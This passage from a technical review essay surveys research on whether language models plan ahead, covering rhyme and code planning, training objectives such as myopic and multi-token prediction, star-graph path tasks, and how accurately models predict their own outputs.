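Jacopin's results for smaller models agree with those of Ma and Rui. He gave Gemma 2 2B pairs of poems that were identical up to the line break except for one rhyme word, and replaced the state at the line break in one poem with the state from the other, at every layer. The new rhyme appeared in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 of 1,260 without the edit, a difference small enough to be chance. Steering at the line break did have a strong effect on the same model, but it changed the first word of the next line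 rather than the rhyme. When Jacopin added a feature for "around", the model began the line with that word in 703 of 720 cases and then rhymed as usual, as in "Around the beach he soon found out".

This rules out a plan that the model stores mainly at the line break. Jacopin's patch left the rhyme word untouched, so the result doesn't rule out a plan stored there. Maar and colleagues found that steering at the rhyme word works in every model they tested.

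An effect at the line break also doesn't prove that Gemma-3-27B plans its line. The model might copy the rhyme sound to the line break and look it up at the end of the line, as the Qwen-3 models do with the rhyme word. Ma and Rui didn't test whether the words in between led to the new rhyme. They also point out that the state at the line break might influence the output only when an experimenter has altered it. The best evidence that this model prepares for its rhyme comes from the test in which Maar and colleagues deleted the first line.

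### Planning in code

Rhymes are an unusually good case for planning, because the last word is constrained before the line begins. Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, looked for planning in computer code as well, using Gemma-2-2B. They counted a model as planning for a later token if a feature met two criteria:

1. The later token is among those that the feature promotes most strongly.
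2. Suppressing the feature earlier on changes the next token and at least one token after that, and removes the later token from the output.

If a feature promotes the token but affects the output only just before the token appears, they call this improvisation.

They first tried the carrot couplet. Gemma-2-2B completed it with "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit", and no feature met both criteria at any point in the line. Features for "habit" mattered only at the last step. The circuit also contained features for the sound of the rhyme and for compulsion, as in "had to grab", which seem to have combined at the end to produce "habit". So Gemma completed the same first line as Claude did, with a good rhyme but no detectable plan.

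The researchers then examined 60 short programming tasks that the model could solve. They found planning in 13 and improvisation in 11. The other 36 received neither label. Many cases were ambiguous, either because the later token was already in the prompt or because suppressing the feature turned the output into nonsense.

One task was to write a Python program that sorts a list of pairs by their second element. The program has to give the position to sort by, which is 1 because Python counts from 0. Eight tokens before writing that "1", the model was about to write a comma. When the researchers suppressed a feature that promotes "1", the model closed the bracket instead of writing the comma. It never wrote the "1", and the program failed its test.

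Another of their examples is doubtful. The model had to compute a tetrahedral number with the formula $n(n+1)(n+2)/6$. The researchers trace the plan to write the "2" back to a feature at the word "find" in the instructions. But the instructions open with "Write a function to find", and the name of the number comes later. A hidden state can't depend on text that follows it, so the state at "find" could not have contained a plan for this formula. The feature may promote "2" in many contexts, and suppressing it may have disturbed the model in some other way. If a feature like this can meet the criteria, some of the 13 cases may not be planning.

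Nainani and colleagues also gave the 24 labelled tasks to the base version of the model, which had not been trained to follow instructions. It solved all 11 improvisation tasks but only 7 of the 13 planning tasks. In the tetrahedral task, it had features for the correct "2" but also for a minus sign that belonged to a wrong formula. When the researchers suppressed the minus-sign features, it wrote the correct formula. They conclude that training to follow instructions improves planning rather than creating it. However, the comparison is small, and the planning tasks may simply have been harder.

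### Why the conclusions differ

The table shows how the four studies compare. The last column gives the distance over which earlier words demonstrably prepared for a later one.

| Study and task | Models | Effect of the edit | Preparation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Maar and colleagues, couplets | 23 models, 1B–32B | Changed the rhyme in every model | At least one word |
| Hanna and Ameisen, "a" or "an" | Qwen-3, 0.6B–14B | Changed the probability of "an" | One word, reliable only at 14B |
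| Hanna and Ameisen, couplets | Qwen-3, 0.6B–14B | Gave the new rhyme about 40% of the time at 8B and 14B | None found |
| Ma and Rui, couplets | 14 models, 0.6B–70B | At the line break, redirected the rhyme only in Gemma-3-27B (63%) | Not tested |
| Nainani and colleagues, one couplet | Gemma-2-2B | No early effect on the rhyme | None found |
| Nainani and colleagues, code | Gemma-2-2B | Met both criteria in 13 of 60 tasks | Up to eight tokens in the sorting task |

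These studies all use the word "planning", but they define it differently. Read literally, the criteria of Nainani and colleagues exclude "an accountant", the clearest case that Hanna and Ameisen found. They require that suppressing a feature change a token between the next one and the planned one, and there is no token between "an" and "accountant". They also require a feature that promotes a particular token, so a model that prepares only for a sound, as the models of Maar and colleagues mostly seemed to, could fail to meet them.

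Ma and Rui count a state as a "planning site" if it drives the later rhyme, which is all they test. A model can therefore have an active planning site without choosing any of its words to suit the ending.

The position of the edit matters just as much. Edits at the line break alone reveal planning in Gemma-3-27B and almost no other model, while edits at the rhyme word have an effect in almost every model, partly because they change what the model later attends to. Maar and colleagues are therefore right that there is something common to all 23 of their models, but "planning" may be too strong a word for much of it. The models can clearly all carry a rhyme sound forward and fit at least the end of the line to it.

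All three couplet studies found that larger models do better on at least some measures. Hanna and Ameisen also found that forward planning develops before backward planning. None of the four studies tested a model with more than 70 billion parameters, and the trend gives some reason to expect more planning in larger models. But the contrast between Gemma-3-27B and Llama-3.1-70B shows that size alone doesn't determine how a model plans.

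### Stories and ordinary prose

Prose rarely fixes a later word as firmly as a rhyme does. Hanna and Ameisen looked for planning in prose using features found in couplets. In a small minority of couplets, Qwen-3 models had a feature for a specific upcoming word, such as "night", that was active before a set phrase like "in the night". The researchers strengthened such features while the models continued the openings of children's stories.

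The models sometimes adapted the sentence to the new word. "She saw a cat and started to follow it" became "She saw a cat in the night", and steering toward "dream" often produced "recurring dream". But even in the best model, only 10% of the continuations made sense, contained the new word and prepared for it. The preparation usually covered a short phrase.

Probes on other kinds of text also suggest a short reach. In *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning* (2026), two models generated random sequences, and the information in their hidden states about later items dropped sharply with distance. This information increased as the sequence grew, until a probe on one of the models could predict coming tokens almost perfectly. That is probably because the output became more regular, which makes it easier to predict even if the model doesn't plan.

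A model could plan a story's events rather than its words, and probes for individual tokens would miss such a plan. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026) had four open models with 24 to 32 billion parameters write 500 stories each, given only the instruction "Write a long story". Another language model marked the main events, about 12 per story, and labelled each by whether it changed something within a character, between characters or in the story's world. The researchers then used linear probes at the end of each event to predict the labels of later events.

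In every model, the probes beat a baseline that used only how common each label was, and their advantage extended at least four events ahead (about a third of an average story).

Jung and colleagues tested whether the story so far would allow the same predictions by training other predictors on the text alone, using vectors from a separate system that represents the meaning of a passage. The probes outperformed both of the main text-based predictors only for the next event, by between 0.04 and 0.09 on a scale where 1 is a perfect score. For later events, the researchers found no reliable evidence that predictions from the hidden states were better than predictions from the story so far. They acknowledge that even the small advantage for the next event might disappear with a better text-based predictor.

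They also tried steering the models. In OLMo, adding the direction that predicted changes between characters raised the share of such events by 17 percentage points at one strength and 26 at a higher one. Adding the opposite direction lowered it by 24 and 33 points. In Gemma, whose hidden states predicted events best, both directions lowered the share, and the text often broke down at high strengths.

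The successful steering doesn't show that OLMo had planned its events. The researchers applied it at every token, so it could have kept pushing the text toward relationships as the model wrote. Much better evidence would be an edit at the end of one event that changed both the next event and the sentences leading up to it.

### How far ahead people plan when they speak

People also begin sentences before they have settled every word. Ferreira and Swets (2002), in *How Incremental Is Language Production?*, asked people to say the answers to addition problems, sometimes in a sentence beginning "The answer is". Without time pressure, harder sums made people start later but didn't slow their speech, so they had apparently worked out the answer before they began speaking. When they had to start before a deadline, harder sums also slowed their speech, so they must have done some of the arithmetic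 while talking.

How far ahead people plan therefore depends on the situation. People also don't necessarily prepare words in the order they say them. In *Ways of Looking Ahead* (2013), Lee, Brown-Schmidt and Watson found that speakers describing pictures planned words together when one depended on the other grammatically.

The agreement tasks offer the closest comparison between language models and human speakers. A person who says "Now there is one dog left" must know the answer is one before choosing "is", and can pause to work it out. The smallest Qwen-3 models, which can't pause, wrote "there are 1 dog", an error a hurried speaker might also make by starting the sentence before finishing the sum.

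## Does training on the next token teach a model to prepare for later ones?

In pre-training, a language model learns from existing text by predicting one token at a time. If the carrot couplet were in that text, training would score the model's prediction at the line break only against "His", the first word of the second line. Anticipating "rabbit" helps little with predicting "His", so it isn't obvious why training would produce a model like Claude 3.5 Haiku, which already has features for "rabbit" active at the line break.

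### How a later word affects an earlier computation

During training, the model predicts the next token at every position of a text at once. The loss at a position is $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the token that comes next, so a confident and correct prediction has a loss close to zero. The training program adds up the losses and calculates the gradient, which measures how a small change in each weight would affect the total. It then adjusts the weights to reduce the total.

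Later positions attend to the line break, so the loss on "rabbit" depends partly on what the network computed there. To separate the two effects, suppose each position $i$ had its own copy $\theta_i$ of the weights $\theta$, and let $\ell_j$ be the loss at position $j$. Then

$$\nabla_\theta \sum_j \ell_j = \sum_i \sum_{j \ge i} \nabla_{\theta_i}\, \ell_j$$

The terms with $j = i$ improve each position's own prediction, while those with $j > i$ change the computation at position $i$ in ways that improve later predictions. If representing "rabbit" at the line break makes the end of the line easier to predict, the terms with $j > i$ strengthen that representation, even though the model never has to predict more than one token ahead.

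A model can learn some planning without this backward signal. After "Someone who handles financial records is", a representation of "accountant" helps to predict the next word, "an", so training on the loss at "is" directly reinforces that representation.

### Pre-caching and breadcrumbs

Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do language models plan ahead for future tokens?*, proposed two explanations for why hidden states contain information about later tokens. According to the pre-caching hypothesis, the model computes some features because they will help with later tokens, even though they don't help predict the next one. According to the breadcrumbs hypothesis, the features that best predict the next token also happen to help with later ones. For instance, a model that has worked out that a text is in French can use this for the next word and every word after it.

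Myopic training distinguishes these by removing the terms with $j > i$ from the gradient. A myopic model can still attend to earlier positions and use the information there, but the losses at later positions no longer influence what the earlier positions compute. If a myopic model does worse than an ordinary one, the difference measures how much pre-caching helps.

They first designed a task where it should help a lot. At each step $n$, the model receives a random number $x_n$ and a switch $z_n$, which is 1 with probability $p$ and otherwise 0. It has to output

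$$y_n = z_n \sum_{i=1}^{10} \sin(10\,x_{n-i}) + (1 - z_n)\,x_n$$

The answer is the current number when the switch is off, and the sum of the sines of the previous ten numbers when it is on. The current step never requires the sine of the current number. But a two-layer network does best if it computes each sine when the number arrives and adds up the stored values later, because otherwise it has to compute ten sines in a single layer.

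The ordinary model learned to do this. A linear probe could read $\sin(10x_n)$ from the state after the first layer, and it could not have computed the sine from $x_n$ because the two are practically uncorrelated. When the switch was always on, the ordinary model's loss was 0.0074, while the myopic model's was 1.26, no better than always answering zero. With $p = 0.01$, a given sine has a $0.99^{10}$, or about 90%, chance of never being used, but the ordinary model still computed the sines and did far better than the myopic one.

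Ordinary text gave a very different result. The researchers trained models with GPT-2's architecture (124 million parameters) on 64-token passages. The ordinary model had a loss of 3.28 and the myopic one 3.40, while a model that could not use earlier positions had a loss of 5.33. The myopic model therefore kept about 94% of the ordinary model's improvement from using earlier text.

They also trained a model only to predict the next token, while letting it read the ordinary model's earlier states. Its loss was 3.26, so the ordinary model was giving up very little next-token accuracy to prepare for later tokens. Both results support the breadcrumbs hypothesis.

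The gap between ordinary and myopic training grew with model size in Pythia models of 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. However, both versions started from models that had already been trained the ordinary way, so the myopic ones may have kept some of the preparation learned then. The passages were also only 64 tokens long, so the experiment could not detect benefits that come hundreds of tokens later.

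Pre-caching mattered much more for multiplication. When multiplying a four-digit number by an eight-digit one, an ordinary GPT-2 model was right 99% of the time and a myopic one 26%. Padding the numbers with extra zeros helped the ordinary model, which could apparently use the additional positions for calculation, but it reduced the myopic model's accuracy on two five-digit numbers from 39% to 5%. Whether next-token training teaches preparation therefore depends on how much preparation helps predict later tokens, and it seems to help only a little with most words in ordinary prose.

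### Features that look useless for the next token

In *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026) identify a third way for such features to arise. A network uses the same weights at every position, so if a feature helps predict the next token at one position, the network may also compute it at positions where it doesn't help. This effect, which they call circuit sharing, can leave useful information at an earlier position even if no later loss trained that position to compute it.

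For example, the researchers trained a small model on moves in the board game Othello and could partly read from it the contents of squares that had no effect on which moves were legal next. They repeated the training to trace how different parts of the gradient contributed. The signal from later moves and the shared weights both affected how the model represented these squares, while the signal from the immediate next move had no clear effect.

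Rofin and colleagues also compared ordinary and myopic training on simple children's stories. The loss was 2.53 for ordinary models and 3.29 for myopic ones, a much larger gap than Wu and colleagues found. The models were tiny and the training was short. Part of the difference may also come from how each group blocked the training signal from later losses. Wu and colleagues let later losses train the weights that turn earlier hidden states into keys and values. Rofin and colleagues describe blocking the signal after that step, which would also make it harder for a model to learn to read earlier positions.

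It would have been too expensive to retrain a large model in this way, so for Google's Gemma 2 2B they studied the finished model. They took 14,565 features from one of its middle layers and removed each in turn at a token where it was strongly active. Then they measured how much this changed the model's predictions over a window of ten tokens. If $d_j$ is the change in the prediction of token $j$ after they removed feature $w$ at position $i$, their measure is

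$$Q(w) = \frac{\sum_{j > i+1} d_j}{d_{i+1}}$$

A feature with a high $Q$ mainly affects later predictions. If removing it changes the next prediction by 0.1 and the later ones by a total of 0.5, then $Q$ is 5.

Next, they trained linear maps to predict tokens up to five places ahead from the same hidden states, and checked which features the maps relied on. If pre-caching explained why later tokens can be predicted, the maps should have relied more on features with a high $Q$. Instead, the maps relied less on those features at every distance. The researchers call this strong evidence for breadcrumbs.

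This is good evidence about the average feature but weaker evidence against planning, because a feature can be useful for the next token as a result of planning. For example, Hanna and Ameisen found a feature for "accountant" in a Qwen-3 model. Removing it would immediately make "an" less likely, which lowers its $Q$. It would therefore count as serving the next token, even though it is part of the clearest case of planning in open models.

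A linear map can also miss preparation. In the task with the sines, each stored value is only one of ten that the model will add together, so it predicts any single later output poorly, even though the model computed it purely for later use. A few features that prepare for rhymes would hardly affect a correlation across more than 14,000 features. The measure also describes the finished model, so it can't show why a feature first developed.

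Many features with a very high or very low $Q$ had to do with code or the formal structure of text. Strengthening features with a high $Q$ made the model write more code and punctuation than usual. This fits the results of Nainani and colleagues, who found signs of planning in the same model when it wrote programs but not when it completed the carrot couplet.

### A path the model fails to learn

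*The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) introduces a task in which next-token training fails to teach planning even though the solution is simple. The task uses a star-shaped graph, with several arms leading out from a central node. The model gets a shuffled list of the graph's connections, along with the central node and the node at the end of one arm, and has to write the path between those two nodes.

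Suppose the connections are 2→9, 5→3, 8→2, 7→4, 5→8 and 3→7, and the model must give the path from 5 to 9, which is 5, 8, 2, 9. Only the first step is hard, because 5 leads to both 8 and 3. It becomes easy if the model works backward from 9, because only 2 leads to 9, only 8 leads to 2, and only 5 leads to 8.

During training, however, the model always receives the correct path so far, a method known as teacher forcing. To predict the 2, it receives "5, 8" and can just look for the connection that starts with 8, without working out where the path leads. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to involuntary cues from its trainer.

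Once the model has learned this shortcut, the only remaining signal is whether it got the first step right. To get that step right, it has to combine several backward lookups, and a mistake in any of them leads to an arbitrary node. If each of four lookups has ten candidate operations, for example, only one of the 10,000 combinations may work, and a combination with three correct lookups scores no better than one with none. Under certain assumptions, the search provably takes exponentially longer as the number of lookups grows.

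They trained two sizes of GPT model and a Mamba model, which has a different architecture, on up to 200,000 examples. All of them learned the training examples perfectly. On new graphs of the same shape, the models did about as well as choosing an arm at random, which is right 50% of the time with two arms and 20% with five. When the researchers supplied a random first step, the models nearly always followed that arm to its end, whether or not it led to the goal.

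The models could learn the task in other forms. They did much better when they had to write the path from the goal to the centre. Some also succeeded when the researchers replaced the correct path in the training input with uninformative tokens, which left nothing to copy. In most cases, though, the replacement made the task so hard that the models couldn't fit the training examples.

The model goes wrong at its first choice, so this failure differs from errors that build up over a long answer. It is also consistent with the chain rule, because the network is able to compute the correct probabilities but training doesn't find them. *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025) reports that the task remains unsolved even with plenty of data and attributes the failure to how training searches for a solution.

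The gradient from later tokens doesn't teach the model to prepare here either. It reinforces a computation at an earlier position only if later predictions depend on the result, and once the correct path so far is in the text, the model can predict the next step from that text alone. Rhyming may be similar. At the end of a line, a model can get the sound it has to match from the first line, so training does less to encourage preparing an ending in advance. This could explain why so many open models look up the rhyme late.

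Bachmann and Nagarajan suspect, but did not test, that the same thing happens with stories. Suppose a novel introduces a conflict, then a backstory, and finally a resolution that depends on the backstory. Its author had to decide on the backstory before writing the conflict. But a model in training has already read both when it predicts the resolution, so it can get much of the resolution right by simple deduction. It may then never learn how to set up a conflict that the backstory will resolve.

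The star graph is an extreme case because only one step requires foresight. *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested a tree that branches at every node on the way to the goal, so the model can't copy any of these choices from the list. On this task, next-token training worked better with more data and larger models. Ordinary text probably lies between the two, with some words that are easy to predict from what came before and others that depend on what comes later.

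(Order matters too. *On the Trainability of Masked Diffusion Language Models via Blockwise Locality* (2026) found that left-to-right models stayed near 20% on five-armed graphs, while several diffusion models solved them almost perfectly, although their training was unstable.)

### Training on more than the next token

An obvious remedy is to make the model predict further ahead during training. In multi-token prediction, it has to predict the next $k$ tokens from the same hidden state, using a separate output component for each. If $p_m$ is the probability that component $m$ gives to the correct token, based only on the text up to position $t$, the loss at that position is

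$$\ell_t = -\frac{\log p_1(x_{t+1}) + \dots + \log p_k(x_{t+k})}{k}$$

In the graph above, the model would have to predict both 8 and 2 when it has only received 5. It can no longer find 2 by looking up what follows 8, because it hasn't received the 8. Most of these experiments use the extra predictions only during training, and afterwards the model writes one token at a time as usual.

Huang, Zhou and colleagues found that, on two-armed graphs with paths of five nodes, predicting just two tokens was enough to reach 100% accuracy with 500,000 training examples, while next-token training stayed at 50%. In a simplified two-layer network, the first layer attended to the goal and the second found the node that led to it. They prove that the extra prediction gives the first layer its own training signal, which makes working backward from the goal easier to learn.

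*Beyond Multi-Token Prediction* (Mahajan, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) found that multi-token prediction failed on two-armed graphs with longer paths. Even four extra predictions weren't enough for paths of length 8. The extra tokens may not contain the deciding information if it is further away than the model has to predict.

They therefore trained models to predict a summary of the future text. In one version, the model predicts which words will appear, regardless of their order. This version solved both sizes of graph perfectly, but it is less useful when much of the future text is unrelated to the current passage. In the other version, a second model reads the text from right to left, and the main model learns to predict the second model's hidden state. In models with 3 and 8 billion parameters, this improved results on maths and coding tests by up to 5%.

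In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) instead trained a model to make its next hidden state predictable from its current one and the next token. It solved nearly all star graphs of all three shapes they tried, using the same number of examples as Bachmann and Nagarajan. On children's stories, linear probes also predicted tokens up to 20 places ahead better from a model trained this way than from an ordinary one.

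Several groups have tested such methods on Countdown, a puzzle in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. For example, to make 24 from 90, 8, 20 and 50, it can write 90 × 8 = 720, then 50 − 20 = 30, then 720 ÷ 30 = 24. The first equation is only useful if the later ones are possible, so a model that writes no reasoning beforehand has to look ahead. The table shows the share of puzzles solved. The baselines differ because the models and training differ.

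| Study | Next token only | Best result | What the best model also predicted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Huang, Zhou and colleagues | 60.3% | 64.9% | Seven tokens at once |
| Teoh and colleagues | 33.1% | 58.7% | Its hidden states, up to eight steps ahead |
| Czinczoll, de Melo and colleagues (2026), in *LightMTP* | 46.4% | 58.9% | Several tokens, with a horizon of eight |

Teoh and colleagues found that most calculation errors came in the last equation, apparently because the models had started without a workable solution and then wrote a false equation to reach the target. Czinczoll and colleagues checked whether the target was still reachable after each equation, and found that models trained to look ahead kept it reachable more often. These results are better evidence of planning than the final score, but neither group edited the models' hidden states to test whether they represented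 the later equations in advance.

Huang, Zhou and colleagues found a far larger gain on another puzzle, 3-SAT, which requires choosing true or false for each variable so that a logical formula holds. Predicting seven tokens raised accuracy from 10.4% to 87.5%.

General language tests show much smaller benefits. *Better & Faster Large Language Models via Multi-token Prediction* (Gloeckle, Youbi Idrissi and colleagues, 2024) found no improvement on multiple-choice questions for models with 7 billion parameters, though summaries improved. Teoh and colleagues' method raised the average multiple-choice score of a model with 1.3 billion parameters from 58.82 to 59.21.

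Training a model to predict further ahead can also make it worse at predicting the next token. Czinczoll and colleagues compared several methods in models with about 1.5 billion parameters. Models trained to predict several separate tokens did worse than ordinarily trained models on all the general language measures, even though most of them had received more training text. Czinczoll and colleagues' own method, which trains a model to predict its later hidden states, avoided most of this decline and still solved up to 56.7% of Countdown puzzles. Training to predict a learned summary of later text gave only 34.9%, because two of three training runs became unstable.

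These objectives clearly help with puzzles that need foresight, but it's less clear that they make a model plan ordinary text further in advance. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues compared small models trained to predict one token at a time with others trained to predict several, and found no consistent difference in how far ahead the models had information about their output. Some large models already use a mild version of these objectives. For example, DeepSeek trained its V3 model to predict one additional token.

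### Would reinforcement learning reward planning more?

After pre-training, companies usually train models further with reinforcement learning. The model writes an answer, a program or another model scores it, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. This may reward planning more than pre-training does, for two reasons. First, the model has to continue from its own early choices, even bad ones, because there is no correct text to replace them. Second, it can choose words that make a good ending easier to reach, whereas in pre-training somebody else's text already fixes the ending.

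If $c$ is the prompt, $y$ the answer and $R(y)$ its score, the basic form of the gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}[R(y)] = \mathbb{E}\Big[R(y) \sum_i \nabla_\theta \log P(y_i \mid y_{<i}, c)\Big]$$

The score for the whole answer multiplies the term for every token, including the first. So when a couplet scores well because of its ending, training also makes all the words that led to that ending more likely.

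But this wouldn't necessarily solve the star graph. If a model has learned to follow any arm to its end, and it scores 1 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise, its expected score is the probability $p$ that it gives to the correct first step. The gradient is $\nabla_\theta\, p = p\,\nabla_\theta \log p$, which is $p$ times the gradient that next-token training already gives for that step. The model would still have to discover the whole backward method before it did better than chance.

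Reinforcement learning may also encourage a model to write its plans down. *The Depth Ceiling* (2026) studies whether models can discover planning in their hidden states. It uses next-token training because reinforcement learning usually lets models write out intermediate steps, which makes it hard to ensure that the planning stays internal.

The evidence is indirect. Nainani and colleagues found that an instruction-trained Gemma model solved more of their planning tasks than its base version, and Dong and colleagues predicted answer length more accurately from chat models than from base models. Neither comparison separates reinforcement learning from the other training these models received. To test the hypothesis directly, researchers would need to compare the same model just before and after reinforcement learning, without letting it write any reasoning. They would measure whether edits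 to an early hidden state had more effect after it on the words leading up to a planned ending.

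## How accurately can a model say what it will output?

A model can plan a rhyme using only an internal state that affects its later words. Telling a user which rhyme is coming also requires the model to turn that state into an answer, which it may be unable to do. Researchers measure this ability with self-prediction, in which a model says what it would output for a prompt without writing that output first.

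### Why the test asks about a property

*Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2025) describes the best-known version of the test. The researchers ask the model what the second character of its response would be if it received the prompt "What is the next country? Laos, Peru, Fiji". In a separate conversation, they give it the prompt itself. If it answers "Togo", the correct prediction was "o". They run the prompt at temperature 0, so random sampling doesn't limit the score.

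If the researchers asked for the whole output, the model could pass without predicting anything. It could ignore the words around the prompt and answer "Togo" as usual, and its answer would match its actual output. To answer "o", it has to arrive at "Togo" without writing it and then find the second letter. The researchers also forbid written reasoning, because the model could otherwise write "Togo" and copy the letter from it.

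Other questions ask whether the model would continue a number sequence with an even number, whether its answer to an exam question would be one of two given options, or whether it would choose the option that brings in more money. The researchers also ask for the first word of the response, which doesn't fully close the loophole because a model that ignores the question and starts answering the prompt will get the first word right.

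### Training models to predict themselves

Binder and colleagues trained each model on about 30,000 examples of its own behaviour. The prompts came from six datasets, in which the model had to complete sentences from Wikipedia, continue lists of countries or colours, answer science questions, and choose whether to pursue wealth or power. They then tested it on six other datasets, which contained sentences from stories, lists of animals, lists of English words, a broad set of exam questions, and dilemmas about short-term gain and self-preservation.

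On these new datasets, the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-4o rose from 32.6% to 49.4%, Llama 70B's from 26.4% to 48.5%, and GPT-3.5's from 16.3% to 37.3%. Before training, the models refused to answer about half of these questions, and the researchers counted each refusal as a wrong prediction, so part of the rise came from the models learning to answer at all.

An accuracy of 49.4% also means little without a baseline. If a model continues number sequences with an even number 80% of the time, it can score 80% by always predicting "even". The researchers therefore compared each score with the score from always guessing the model's most common answer to that kind of question. Before training, the models did about as well as this baseline. After training, they beat it on average, though not for every property.

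A model could beat the baseline just by learning the patterns in the 30,000 examples of its behaviour. To test this, the researchers used a method called cross-prediction, in which they trained a second model on the same number and mix of examples of the first model's behaviour. Llama 70B predicted its own behaviour with 48.5% accuracy, 17 percentage points higher than the 31.8% achieved by GPT-4o, the more capable model. GPT-4o also predicted its own behaviour better than Llama did, with 49.4% accuracy against 36.6%. GPT-3.5's advantage in predicting itself was only 0.8 points.

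More examples didn't close the gap, because GPT-4o's accuracy in predicting Llama stopped improving after about 10,000. Telling GPT-4o that it was predicting another model, by changing "you" to "another model" in the questions, also made little difference. Its accuracy in predicting GPT-4 went from 34.9% to 35.7%, far below the 48.6% that GPT-4 achieved for itself.

The trained models also learned to predict how likely each answer was, although their training examples contained only the most likely answer. Suppose a model asked for an animal says "cat" 60% of the time, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10%. It should then predict that the second character will be "a" with probability 0.7 and "e" with probability 0.3. On the lists of animals, training reduced the average error in Llama's predicted probabilities from 23.0 to 8.7 percentage points. The error was 21.3 points for another model trained to predict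 Llama's output.

In a further experiment, after GPT-4o had learned to predict its own answers, the researchers trained it on 1,000 answers that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had given to ordinary prompts. This training included no questions about hypothetical behaviour. Where it changed GPT-4o's answers to other prompts, the model's predictions matched the new answer 35.4% of the time and the old one 21.7%. A model that had only memorised facts about its earlier behaviour should have predicted the old answers more often.

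These results show that a model can predict some facts about its own short answers better than another model with similar evidence can. Later studies dispute whether it does so by accessing its internal state.

### The second word is much harder than the first

Accuracy falls quickly with distance, even after training. GPT-4o's scores were:

| Predicting the … of its response | First | Second | Third |
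| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Character | 58.4% | 49.3% | 38.7% |
| Word | 61.6% | 15.1% | 8.6% |

The second and third characters usually belong to the first word, so a model that has worked out that word only needs to spell it. Accuracy fell sharply for the second word, which requires the model to work out more of the response, and for the third word GPT-4o did no better than guessing the most common answer. The loophole may also partly explain the high score for the first word.

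Binder and colleagues also asked models to predict properties of longer outputs: the name of the main character in a story they would write, the number of words in a response, whether a film review would be positive, and whether an answer would be correct. The researchers left these properties out of the main experiments because most models failed to beat the baseline on them.

*Me, Myself, and π* (Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) reports much better results for later words, from models with no special training. Its test suite, Introspect-Bench, includes 200 open-ended questions for which a model has to predict the $k$-th word of its own answer. Accuracy ranged from 38.2% for Hermes 4 405B to 60.4% for Llama 3.3 70B.

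These percentages are hard to interpret. The main text gives $k$ as 1 to 10, but the appendix says 1 to 3. The paper doesn't break the scores down by $k$ or compare them with guessing the most common word. For $k = 1$, a model can again succeed by starting its answer. GPT-4o scored 55.8%, while in the table above its three word scores average 28%. Perhaps the questions in Introspect-Bench, which came from a set of creative writing tasks, produced more formulaic openings.

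### Forecasting a verdict

Introspect-Bench also tests whether a model can predict the conclusion of a long piece of reasoning. The researchers generated 750 ethical dilemmas, each with two options, and kept the 196 on which three other models disagreed most. They then asked the model for three pairs of probabilities:

1. its verdict after writing out its reasoning, averaged over ten runs ($p$)
2. its forecast of that verdict, without writing any reasoning ($p'$)
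3. its immediate verdict, also without reasoning ($p^*$)

They measured how far the second and third were from the first with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are the same:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_{x \in \{A, B\}} p(x) \log \frac{p(x)}{q(x)}$$

Suppose a model gives option A a probability of 0.8 after reasoning. A forecast of 0.7 would have a divergence of about 0.03 from that verdict, and an immediate verdict of 0.5 would have a divergence of about 0.19. For OpenAI's GPT-5.2, the forecast was on average much closer to the reasoned verdict than the immediate verdict was.

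The paper's claim that this "definitively shows" that models have access to their long-term behaviour is too strong. The divergence heavily penalises confident mistakes, so a forecast can score better than the immediate verdict just by being more cautious. GPT-5.2 is also missing from the paper's list of models, and one citation has a row of X's in place of a number, so the draft seems to have had little checking.

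Another possible explanation is that asking for a forecast makes the model read the dilemma more broadly, without running through the reasoning it would later write. In an experiment on Qwen3-32B, one late layer spread its attention more widely over the dilemma when the model made a forecast than when it gave an immediate verdict. Copying this attention pattern into the immediate verdict reproduced 23.9% of the difference between the two answers.

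### Why a model can rehearse only a short answer silently

Binder and colleagues suggest that a model predicts its answer by simulating it. Asked for the second letter of the word it would write after "Near the summits of Mount", the model might compute "Fuji" in its early layers and then extract the "u" in its later layers. This would explain why prediction works for short answers and fails for long ones.

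As a rough model, suppose a network has $D$ layers, needs $d$ of them to work out each word, and needs another $r$ to find the property in question. It can simulate $n$ words in one forward pass only if

$$n\,d + r \le D$$

Suppose a model has 80 layers, and working out a word takes 50 of them and working out a letter takes 20. One word and one letter would fit, but a second word would bring the total to 120, more than the model has. The real numbers vary, and a network can work out a stock phrase such as "once upon a time" all at once, but every word that depends on the one before it adds to the number of layers needed.

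The question is several tokens long, so the network can do some of the work at different positions. But information can't move back to lower layers, so extra positions only let the network do more calculations in parallel. They don't lengthen the longest chain of steps. When the model writes, the chain can get longer because each token it writes becomes input to a new forward pass.

The limit applies to rehearsing the words, but predicting some facts about a long answer doesn't require rehearsing it. Claude's state at the line break contained "rabbit" before Claude had the words leading up to it. GPT-5.2 might predict its verdict because the dilemma itself makes one option more attractive. Similarly, a model could predict that it will refuse a harmful request without composing the refusal.

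Depth can't be the only obstacle, though. Dong and colleagues trained probes on the model's state at the end of the prompt, and the probes predicted a response's length far better than the model did when asked.

### Length, cost and time

Models can misjudge the length of a text even after writing it. *LIFEBench* (2025) asked models to write texts of a given length and then state how many words they had written. The stated counts were closer to the requested length than the real counts were. A model that makes this mistake will probably also misjudge the length of a text it has yet to write, so some errors in forecasts of length don't come from failing to predict the text.

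Other errors come from events the model doesn't foresee. *How Much is Left?* used a probe to estimate how much text a model still had to write. When the model wrote a word such as "Wait" to take back a step, the estimate jumped by more than 70 tokens on average, so the model's earlier internal state apparently didn't reflect the coming correction.

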